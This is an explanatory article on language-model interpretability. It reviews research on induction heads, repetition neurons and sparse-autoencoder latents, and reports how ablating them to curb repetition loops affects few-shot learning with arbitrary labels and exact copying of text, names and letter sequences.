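# What language models lose when their repetition circuits are suppressed

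## What are repetition circuits, and why might suppressing them do harm?

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word), adding it to the text, and predicting again. Sometimes it falls into a loop and repeats the same phrase until the output reaches its length limit. Researchers who study open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change, have found parts that contribute to loops. These parts are loosely called "repetition circuits". Suppressing them is an obvious way to try to stop loops, but it could do harm because some of them also help a model quote text, continue a pattern or pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

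### One loop and three useful behaviours that resemble it

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all Volans, with the numbering intact. With the model's reasoning mode off, this prompt produced a loop in seven of eight runs. In other loops, the model repeats one short phrase word for word.

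The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, regardless of why it appeared. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a more selective penalty, describes how a strong penalty stops loops but damages formatting and fluency, while a weak one leaves the loops in place. Lazaridis and colleagues saw this damage when the larger Gemma 4 E4B wrote code in the language Rust under a strong penalty. In 22 of 30 samples, the code ran to the maximum length with steadily worsening syntax. Correct Rust can repeat the command `writeln!` as often as needed, but in one of these samples the model had already used it and so switched to `writable!`, which does not exist.

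Copying is useful when the task calls for repetition. The clearest case is exact copying, where the output has to match the source token for token, as with an order number or a variable name. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, compare copying the string "oane dnn t ephzawfeew eausr lthii" with copying "the false azure in the windowpane", which uses the same characters. A reader can copy the phrase in whole words, but not the scrambled string.

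Pattern completion is slightly different. After X H X, the next letter in the alternating pattern is H, and after Q A Q it is A. The letters change from case to case, so the right completion depends on their arrangement.

Few-shot learning means doing a task from a small number of worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this with patterns. Their prompts show strings such as X H X H with the label "Foo" and random strings such as Z E W F with the label "Bar", then ask for the label of a new string. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, chose correctly 67.3% of the time after five examples and 91.3% after ten, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are nonsense words, so the model had to get their meaning from the examples. Copying alone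 would not have been enough, because both labels were in the prompt. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, use the same design. Both studies therefore test whether a model can recognise and label a pattern, not whether it can complete one by writing the H that follows X H X.

In-context learning is the broader term for any use of information in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This score reflects a general ability, so a drop in it does not show which task the model has become worse at.

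### The parts of a transformer that matter for copying

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Every component in a layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result to the vector for later components to read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

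Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" vector at each position so far. The better the two match, the more strongly the head attends to that position and the more information it adds from there to the current one. Feed-forward neurons work within a single position. Each adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation value. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons, so Doan and colleagues expected neurons to allow finer control than heads.

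### How an induction head continues A B C A B

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, it finds the first B and raises the probability that C comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

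1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the token there. The third position holds C. Its residual stream now also carries the information that B came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head operates at the last position, which holds B. Its query matches any key that carries the information "B came before". The third position has such a key, so the head attends to it, reads the C and adds a vector that raises the score of C.

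The second head depends on the output of the first, so ordinary one-layer models do not develop induction heads. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones.

Extending the example by one token shows how an induction head can contribute to loops. The sixth position now holds C. The fourth position holds A, along with the information that C came before it, so the induction head raises the score of A. It then raises the score of B, and then of C again. Nothing in the two steps ends the cycle. In a real model, many other components also add to the scores, so an active induction head does not cause a loop by itself.

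The same rule can also cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed in training. The models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that a looser version of the mechanism, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning. Their evidence for this was causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones.

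In large models, researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Crosbie and Shutova feed the model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times and give each head a prefix-matching score, which is the average attention it pays to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98. The score measures where a head attends but does not prove that the head then raises the probability of the right token, and Crosbie and Shutova treat it as a proxy.

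Feucht and colleagues distinguish "token" induction heads, which attend to the next token to copy, from "concept" induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word such as "windowpane" and carry the word as a unit. Function vector heads, which also come up in this research, are attention heads whose output summarizes a task, such as "give the opposite", shown by examples in the prompt.

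### Repetition neurons and repetition latents

A repetition neuron is a feed-forward neuron that is more active after a loop begins than before it. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) ranked neurons by that difference and found that the top few grow more active as the loop continues. The last layer has the most repetition neurons, and the middle layers have a second cluster. In one test, they increased these neurons' activation while the model Gemma-2B was partway through a sentence about kitchen sinks. The model finished the sentence, then repeated an earlier one about stainless steel sinks being durable and easy to clean. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons lead the model to treat copying as its task, much as examples in a prompt set a task. This is still a hypothesis, but the example fits it, because the model copied text from before the intervention instead of repeating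 the next word over and over.

Latents come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activations as a small number of active latents. The usual reason for the extra step is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If *x* is the activation vector at some point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

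where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of one latent. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given token. A repetition latent is one whose artificial activation makes the model's output more repetitive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, found theirs by turning latents up and scoring the resulting text. The standard differs from the one for neurons. A neuron qualifies because it is active during loops, which could be a consequence of the loop, while a latent has to change the output.

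### Ways to suppress a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This is simple but crude, because zero is an arbitrary value that the component may rarely produce. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zeroing can push a model far outside its normal range of activations. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can cause trouble, because later components read the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that an unfamiliar value there can disrupt components that do matter.

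Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. Crosbie and Shutova averaged each head's output over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens. Replacing the output with this average keeps what the head adds to every text and removes what varies between texts. For an induction head, the part that varies includes which token to copy.

Gentler methods leave the component running. Scaling down multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. A multiplier above 1 would amplify the output, and a negative one would reverse it. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation vector, so *x* becomes *x* + λ*d*, where *d* might be the direction of a repetition latent. A positive λ strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative λ weakens it.

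All of these interventions can hurt a model for reasons unrelated to copying. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, so some loss is expected whatever the components do. A random control measures that background loss by applying the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same kind and number. For either type of ablation, this means removing random heads or neurons. Crosbie and Shutova also draw their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, in case some layers matter more than others. For scaling, the control applies the same multiplier to random components, since even a partial disturbance can do damage. For steering, the control is a push of the same size in an unrelated direction, because any large enough push can take a model outside its normal range.

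When Hiraoka and Inui forced randomly chosen neurons to be more active, many outputs became repetitive. Repetition neurons had a stronger effect, but without the random neurons as a control, all of that effect would have seemed specific to repetition neurons.

A component that passes a random control may not be specific to one task. Li and Subramani looked for the components behind six tasks in five models. When they worked with whole heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, depending on how they identified the components. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. So a claim that a head is specific to copying also needs a comparison with unrelated tasks.

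### Why loops and in-context learning may share a root

The idea that loops and in-context learning have a common source goes back to Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. They showed that if a prompt repeats the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B writes "A" after the next "Answer is" climbs from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions had a similar effect in every model they tried from two families, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even repeating strings of random tokens had this effect.

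They then kept just two tokens of each repeated sentence and replaced the rest with random ones. The link between the two tokens still grew stronger each time they appeared together. For adjacent tokens, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. For non-adjacent tokens, it rose to about 0.2, with little difference by distance.

This matters because a few-shot prompt looks a lot like a loop with some of the words changed. The questions differ, but "Answer:" recurs each time, followed by one of a few labels. Yan and colleagues showed that this repetition helps keep a model's answers in the expected form. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, they blanked out the questions and the text of the options in the examples, and LLaMA-65B still answered with a letter from A to D. It became much less likely to do so when they replaced the option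 letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents that varied between examples.

It can also create false connections. In another experiment, the examples were all valid, but the correct answer to each was D. Compared with a balanced set, five such examples raised accuracy on test questions whose answer was D from 59.5% to 77.2%, and lowered accuracy on the other questions from 64.4% to 58.1%. The model had picked up a link between "Answer:" and "D" that was unrelated to the questions.

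Training may produce this strengthening effect because predicting repetition helps a model predict ordinary text. In a large sample of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. When they stopped each token from attending to the one before it, the strengthening effect became about ten times weaker. This is consistent with the effect depending on the first step of induction, where a head copies information from the previous token. But they blocked this attention throughout the model, so the result does not identify particular heads, and their experiments covered only surface patterns.

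A later paper, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It analyzes attention over a very long input whose statistics stay constant. In that limit, a head's output depends only on the current token and a statistical summary of the input. The paper shows that such heads can learn a linear rule from examples, and that text generation becomes a process in which each token depends only on the one before it, which can settle into a cycle. This supports a common root for few-shot learning and loops, although the assumptions are far from ordinary prompts. The result doesn't cover exact copying, because a head that retains only a summary has lost the individual tokens it would need to quote, so it provides little evidence on whether quoting shares that root.

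Because the two behaviors have a common origin in training, the same heads, neurons and latents may produce both. This overlap is not guaranteed, but it is likely enough to test. If the components are shared, removing them will harm performance on other tasks, and the tests should measure which tasks and by how much.

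## How much few-shot learning is lost when induction heads are removed?

The loss depends on the task. When the labels in a prompt are arbitrary, removing the 1% to 3% of heads with the highest induction scores can reduce a model's accuracy almost to chance. The same removal barely affects sentiment classification with the labels "Positive" and "Negative". Researchers also disagree about how much of the loss comes from induction, because some heads that carry a summary of the task also have fairly high induction scores. Their experiments measured few-shot accuracy, the prediction of ordinary text and, in one case, copying, but none counted repetition loops.

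### The earliest ablations did not measure few-shot accuracy

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, removing one attention head at a time at many points in training. Some models had only attention layers, and others also had feed-forward layers. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning they measured came from induction heads. They treated the result for models with feed-forward layers as only suggestive, because removing a head can also disturb the neurons that receive its output. They ran no ablations on their large models, which have more heads to test and need more compute per test.

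The score is how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Once induction heads had formed, the difference was about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

This difference is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. The texts are not lists of worked examples, so a model can do well by predicting recurring names and phrases. The difference also stayed near 0.4 across models of very different sizes, although larger models are generally better at few-shot tasks. It can also rise when a model gets worse. Removing most of the heads that were not induction heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that only the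 context can help with, so the model gains more from context.

Researchers found one hint that induction heads may help with few-shot tasks. They gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When the model had to give the number, one induction head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. A head would need to do this to help with classification, but the researchers did not remove it to see whether the answers got worse.

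### Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova ran that kind of test on two open models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They mean-ablated the 1% and then the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, or about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B.

Besides the alternating letters described earlier, the tests included mirrored strings such as G L O L G and pairs of words. A fruit followed by an animal was labeled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was labeled "Bar". For the test pair "mango shark", the examples did not include "mango monkey", so the model had to match categories instead of words. The tests also included ordinary language tasks, first with natural labels and then with "Foo" and "Bar".

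The table gives the percentage accuracy that Crosbie and Shutova measured for Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt (20 for the task with four labels). Guessing would score 50%, or 25% on the four-label task.

| Task and labels | All heads | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters, Foo/Bar | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
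| Mirrored letters, Foo/Bar | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, Foo/Bar | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four nonsense labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Film-review sentiment, Positive/Negative | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Film-review sentiment, Foo/Bar | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 70.5 | 92.5 |
| Is the sentence subjective? Yes/No | 74.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 60.3 | 69.9 |
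| Is the sentence subjective? Foo/Bar | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 65.3 |
| Is it hate speech? Yes/No | 80.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| Is it hate speech? Foo/Bar | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 56.5 | 63.0 |

The paper's reported loss of "up to ~32%" is a drop of about 32 percentage points in accuracy on the alternating-letters task after removing the top 1% of induction heads. Removing 3% lowered accuracy by 39.8 points and left the model close to guessing. Removing random heads instead lowered accuracy by 5.4 points at 1% and 11.6 at 3%, so the loss beyond the control was about 26 and 28 points. With only five examples, the intact model had learned less, and removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered its accuracy by about 5 points.

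InternLM2-20B lost less accuracy on the letter tasks. When Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% of its induction heads, its accuracy on the alternating pattern fell from 88.1% to 73.4%, and it hardly changed when they removed 3%. But on the word pairs with four labels, removing the top 3% lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%, while removing 3% of heads at random lowered it by only 4.2 points.

For ordinary language tasks, the paper mainly reports the change in "ICL benefit", the accuracy with ten examples minus the accuracy with none. This measure can make a small loss in accuracy look large. Llama-3-8B's benefit on film reviews fell by 113%, but the model already scored 92.4% without examples, so the benefit started at only 2.2 points. Ten-shot accuracy fell by 2.1 points and zero-shot accuracy rose slightly, which together made the benefit negative.

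When the labels were changed to "Foo" and "Bar", the same removal caused a far larger loss, 23.3 points. The reviews still express approval or disapproval, but only the examples show which of these "Foo" stands for. InternLM2-20B was an exception, losing only 0.7 points on the same reviews and labels. But it lost 18.4 points when the task was to label whether one sentence follows from another, again with nonsense labels.

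### Blocked attention and zero ablation

Mean ablation alone cannot show that these heads mattered because of induction. Crosbie and Shutova therefore left the top heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that came right after earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. For the letter patterns, the block covered labels, colons and line breaks.

In Llama-3-8B, blocking attention in these heads caused most of the accuracy loss that full removal caused. Accuracy on alternating letters fell to 65.3% when the top 1% of heads were blocked and to 58.7% for the top 3%. In InternLM2-20B, blocking was more harmful than removal. With 3% of heads, accuracy on the same task was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. One possible reason is that a head's attention weights always sum to one, so a blocked head attends more to other tokens and adds irrelevant information, while a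 removed head adds only its average output. The results support the idea that these heads work by induction, but the paper has no control that blocks the same positions in random heads, and it includes blocking tests only on the abstract patterns.

Zero ablation lowered scores about as much as mean ablation. On alternating letters, Llama-3-8B scored 59.5% with the top 1% of induction heads zero-ablated and 59.7% with them mean-ablated. With the top 3% ablated, the scores were 54.3% and 51.5%, respectively.

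The controls differed more. Zeroing a random 3% of heads lowered performance on this task by 0.1 points, while mean-ablating a random 3% lowered it by 11.6. Crosbie and Shutova drew the random heads for zero ablation from any layer but the last, without the layer matching they used for mean ablation. Some of the apparent loss from removing induction heads may therefore come from disturbing important layers, which makes the layer-matched control safer to use, although the change of ablation method could also explain the difference between the controls.

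### Removing induction heads while keeping function vector heads

Even with layers matched, the heads with high induction scores might also do some other job that few-shot learning needs. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined this by comparing induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

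1. They gave the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task properly.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

A head that raises this probability carries information about the task. They ranked the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy after ablation on 19 others, so that no task was used both to choose the heads and to test the effect of removing them.

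In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

That correlation can inflate the apparent effect of removing induction heads. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% of function vector heads is about 20 heads. If one of them is at the 93rd percentile for induction, it ranks about 72nd. Removing the top 2% of induction heads would leave it in place, but removing the top 10%, or 102 heads, would remove it too. The resulting loss of accuracy would then be attributed to induction. Removing 102 random heads as a control would not account for most of this effect, because they would include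 only about two of the 20 function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt first removed 1% to 20% of heads, ranked by each score, without correcting for overlap. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which was still worse than removing random ones, but the two effects converged as they removed more heads. When they repeated the test but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads had about the same effect on few-shot accuracy as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. When they instead kept the top 2% of induction heads and removed function vector heads, accuracy still fell sharply. The gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

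The finding held under zero ablation, and when a head's output was replaced with that of another random head. It is good evidence that a model can do many few-shot tasks without most of its induction heads, with two caveats. First, the function vector score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens, so the ranking method favours function vector heads even on new tasks. Second, a head in the top 2% on both scores stays in place in both tests, so neither test shows what its induction behaviour contributes.

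Function vector heads could account for some of the loss on arbitrary labels in Llama-3-8B, but it would be surprising if they accounted for all of it. Crosbie and Shutova removed only 1% or 3% of heads, and at that level the overlap in the other 12 models was small or absent. But neither paper measured the overlap in Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, or tested those models with their function vector heads protected.

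The correlation may come from how the heads develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it. If so, induction heads could matter a great deal while few-shot learning develops and much less in the finished model. They did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

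### Why the two measures rank the heads differently

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as the earliest ablations had. On this measure, the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function vector heads did, even when they excluded heads that belonged to both groups. The gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

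A 2026 replication helps explain the reversal. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models built in different ways. The first was a standard transformer with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second, the "grown" model, started with four layers and duplicated some of them during training until it also had 36. The third, the "looped" model, ran the text through one block of eight layers twice. "Looping" here refers to this reuse of layers, not to repeated output.

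In all three models, as before, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot answers more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the difference between early and late loss. Kapl and colleagues also tracked the damage at each position in ordinary text after removing 9% of the heads. The harm from losing function vector heads appeared early and then levelled off, but the harm from losing induction heads kept growing, as one would expect if they help by finding earlier text to copy, since there is more of it later in a text.

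The score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, so it misses damage that is equal at both positions. If an ablation raises both losses by 0.3, the score does not change. If it raises the loss by 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the score falls by 0.2. The score therefore captures the growing harm from removing induction heads but misses much of the steady harm from removing function vector heads. A few-shot test instead measures the model's answer at the end of a prompt full of examples, where a summary of the task is most useful.

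Kapl and colleagues found that when they removed a larger share of heads, losing induction heads hurt few-shot answers more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Duplicating layers also duplicates the heads inside them, and 10 of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads came from two early ones. So the damage from removing induction heads may depend on how a model was built as well as on its size. But they trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

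### Removing a single head in small models

Saldaña Ulloa (2026) made the smallest intervention in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroing only the strongest induction head in each of eight models with at most 410 million parameters. For comparison, Saldaña Ulloa also removed 24 random heads, one at a time. The test was a synthetic copying task, so it bears on few-shot learning only indirectly. Feucht and colleagues tested copying in more detail.

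Removing the induction head had a significantly larger effect than removing random heads in three models: OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, removing the head did considerable damage, but not clearly more than removing a random one. A weak result from removing one head is hard to interpret because another head that does similar work can hide the loss, as Olsson and colleagues pointed out.

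Saldaña Ulloa also removed the feed-forward block from the induction head's layer. This did more damage than removing the head in the five models where the head's effect was not significant, and less in the three where it was. The comparison is uneven because a block is a much larger part of a layer than one head. Still, removing other parts of the layer can damage copying as much as removing the induction head does, so such damage alone does not identify an induction head.

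### Tasks that depend on induction heads and tasks that mostly do not

Induction heads matter most when the model can learn what a label means only from the prompt. In hate speech classification with the labels "Yes" and "No", ten examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 70.0% to 80.2%, and removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered it only to 79.8%. With "Foo" and "Bar", which have no meaning of their own as labels, the same removal lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 51.4%.

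Removing induction heads can reduce few-shot accuracy even when the labels are natural. Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B on whether a sentence contained personal opinions, using the labels "Yes" and "No". The model scored only 52.6% without examples, so it evidently relied on them to interpret the question. Adding examples raised its score by 22 points, and removing the top 1% of induction heads erased 14 of those points.

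Removing induction heads least affects tasks the model can largely do already. In translation or finding antonyms, the examples mostly show which task to do, and the model supplies the answer from what it learned in training. Function vector heads seem to be mainly responsible for identifying the task, at least in models above 1 billion parameters. But Yin and Steinhardt averaged their main result over 19 tasks, so a few of them could still depend on induction.

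Removing induction heads to stop loops would put prompts that define their own labels most at risk. After seeing ten examples of each task, a model might still translate a sentence but fail to sort customer complaints into "K2" and "M7".

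## What happens to exact copying when induction heads are removed?

A model that loses its token induction heads tends to lose exact wording before meaning. With 32 of its 1,024 heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied. The damage is greater when the text has no meaning to help the model recall it. In a test of recalling letters in order, removing 50 induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the probability of moving to the correct next letter from 0.98 to 0.28. Removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

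### Telling token heads from concept heads

Feucht and colleagues separated two kinds of copying by measuring how a head's output changes the model's predictions, whereas a prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. They used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "cardinals", which becomes "card" and "inals".

1. They ran the model on a text in which the word was about to appear again, and recorded each head's output.
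2. They inserted one head's recorded output into a run on a different text, at the point where the word would begin.
3. They measured how much the probability of "inals" rose one position later.

When "cardinals" is split into "card" and "inals", a head that copies only the next token can promote "card" but carries no information about "inals". If the probability of "inals" rises, the head is probably carrying the whole word, and this rise is its concept copying score. The token copying score uses random tokens and measures the rise in probability of the next one. Random tokens do not form words, so a head has to copy them one at a time.

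Few heads scored high on both measures. The two scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. Single heads had small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the later token by only 0.0011, and the runner-up raised it by about a tenth as much. Measuring what either kind of head contributes therefore required removing heads in groups.

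They also checked that concept heads carry meaning rather than spelling. They recorded these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. In another test, moving the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one switched the answer to English without changing its meaning.

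### Nonsense strings, English words and translation

The ablation tests used numbered lists. A prompt might give ten French words and the English translations of the first nine, leaving the model to translate the tenth. On other lists, the model had to supply synonyms or antonyms, or exactly copy English words or nonsense such as "ence Camer". Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated more and more heads from the top of each ranking and plotted accuracy as a share of the intact model's.

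In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads destroyed nonsense copying, while translation, synonyms and antonyms declined much more slowly. Removing concept heads had the opposite effect. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads removed, or 8% of all the model's attention heads. General damage from losing heads cannot explain this pattern, because the two kinds of removal mainly harmed different tasks.

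Removing either kind of head barely affected the copying of English words, because the other kind can also copy familiar words. This test is easy, though, since the model sees nine correct copies before it has to make the tenth. When Llama-2-7B had to copy a whole list with 32 token heads removed, it instead wrote sentences that used the words, including one about a long stay in hospital. Llama-3-8B copied the words but left out the numbers.

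The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues cannot firmly explain the Pythia result, but they note that Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models and suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

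Removing concept heads did less harm when Llama-2-7B translated single-token French words than when it translated longer ones, perhaps because a token head can handle a one-token word by itself. The effects of removing the two kinds of head differed most clearly on words of two or three tokens.

Even repeating one short word can depend on concept heads. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same distinction to whether a model keeps using the right pronoun for a person. Zeroing up to 100 concept heads greatly reduced accuracy, while zeroing as many random heads had almost no effect.

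### A copied sentence becomes a paraphrase

For the paraphrasing test, Feucht and colleagues gave models a passage followed by the start of a second copy. The passage began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" and ended with the writer borrowing light from "my poet's fiery orb". The intact Llama-2-7B reproduced the passage word for word. With its top 32 token induction heads removed, the model still described the writer rereading the comments, but it used the phrase "caught myself many times borrowing from his fiery orb".

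Most of the meaning survived, but the new version left out the writer's pleasure and no longer mentioned a poet. OLMo-2-7B's version changed more, with the writer rereading the lines themselves instead of the comments on them. Pythia-6.9B added a claim that the comments were "in general, true". When the researchers removed only 16 heads from Pythia and gave it more of the copy to start from, its output stayed much closer to the original.

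The results for code varied in the same way. The four models had to copy a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Only Llama-3-8B produced a correct rewrite, replacing the loop with one line that does the same job. Llama-2-7B also wrote one line, but it treated the list as a list of lists and used an index that it never defined.

These are single generated examples, so they show what can happen but not how often. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a rate in a different experiment, reported in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base short prompts that named a person and then asked for the name. They left every head in place but stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name. The position that produced the answer could still attend to it.

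Almost half the time, the model then named the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". With two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or none, and it once answered "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel". This intervention removed no heads, so it supports the idea that a model can lose the exact tokens while keeping what they refer to, regardless of which heads are responsible.

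The consequences for a user depend on what the model was meant to copy. The following cases are illustrations, not measurements:

- **A sentence in a summary.** A paraphrase is often acceptable, provided it keeps the meaning.
- **An order number.** "7K-40318" has no meaning for a concept head to carry. One wrong character points to a different order, or to none.
- **A file path.** Every part of "reports/final/summary.txt" is an ordinary word, so a model could write "reports/final/overview.txt". It looks right, but the file does not exist.
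- **A variable name.** If `user_count` becomes `num_users` halfway through a program, the program may stop with an error or use a different variable.
- **A quotation.** A paraphrase inside quotation marks attributes words to someone who did not use them, and a reader has no way to see the mistake without the original.

Paths and variable names may be the riskiest of these. A reader has little reason to check a file path when the wrong word in it is a sensible synonym, whereas a garbled order number might fail a format check.

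### Recalling letters in order

Exact copying requires the right order as well as the right items. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this with lists of 14 different capital letters in random order. Each prompt alternated between a list and its exact copy, and the model had to reproduce the last of ten lists. The score is the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model next recalls the letter that followed it in the list. The table shows the effect of removing 50 heads, averaged over 50 prompts.

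| Model | All heads | Without 50 induction heads | Without 50 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Small errors add up over a long string. Reproducing 14 letters takes 13 correct steps after the first letter. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.98, the model would get the whole string right about 77% of the time. At 0.90 this falls to 25%, and at 0.28 it is practically zero. Real errors probably cluster in certain prompts, so these figures only illustrate the scale, but they suggest that even removing 50 random heads could seriously harm the copying of long strings.

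Removing a single head made almost no difference, and the effects of the two kinds of removal began to differ at about ten heads. Backup heads may explain why removing only a few heads has so little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts random tokens when they appear a second time. Five heads identified by their behaviour accounted for 60.8% of this gain. A larger group of connected heads accounted for nearly all of it, although removing most of the additional heads individually had almost no effect.

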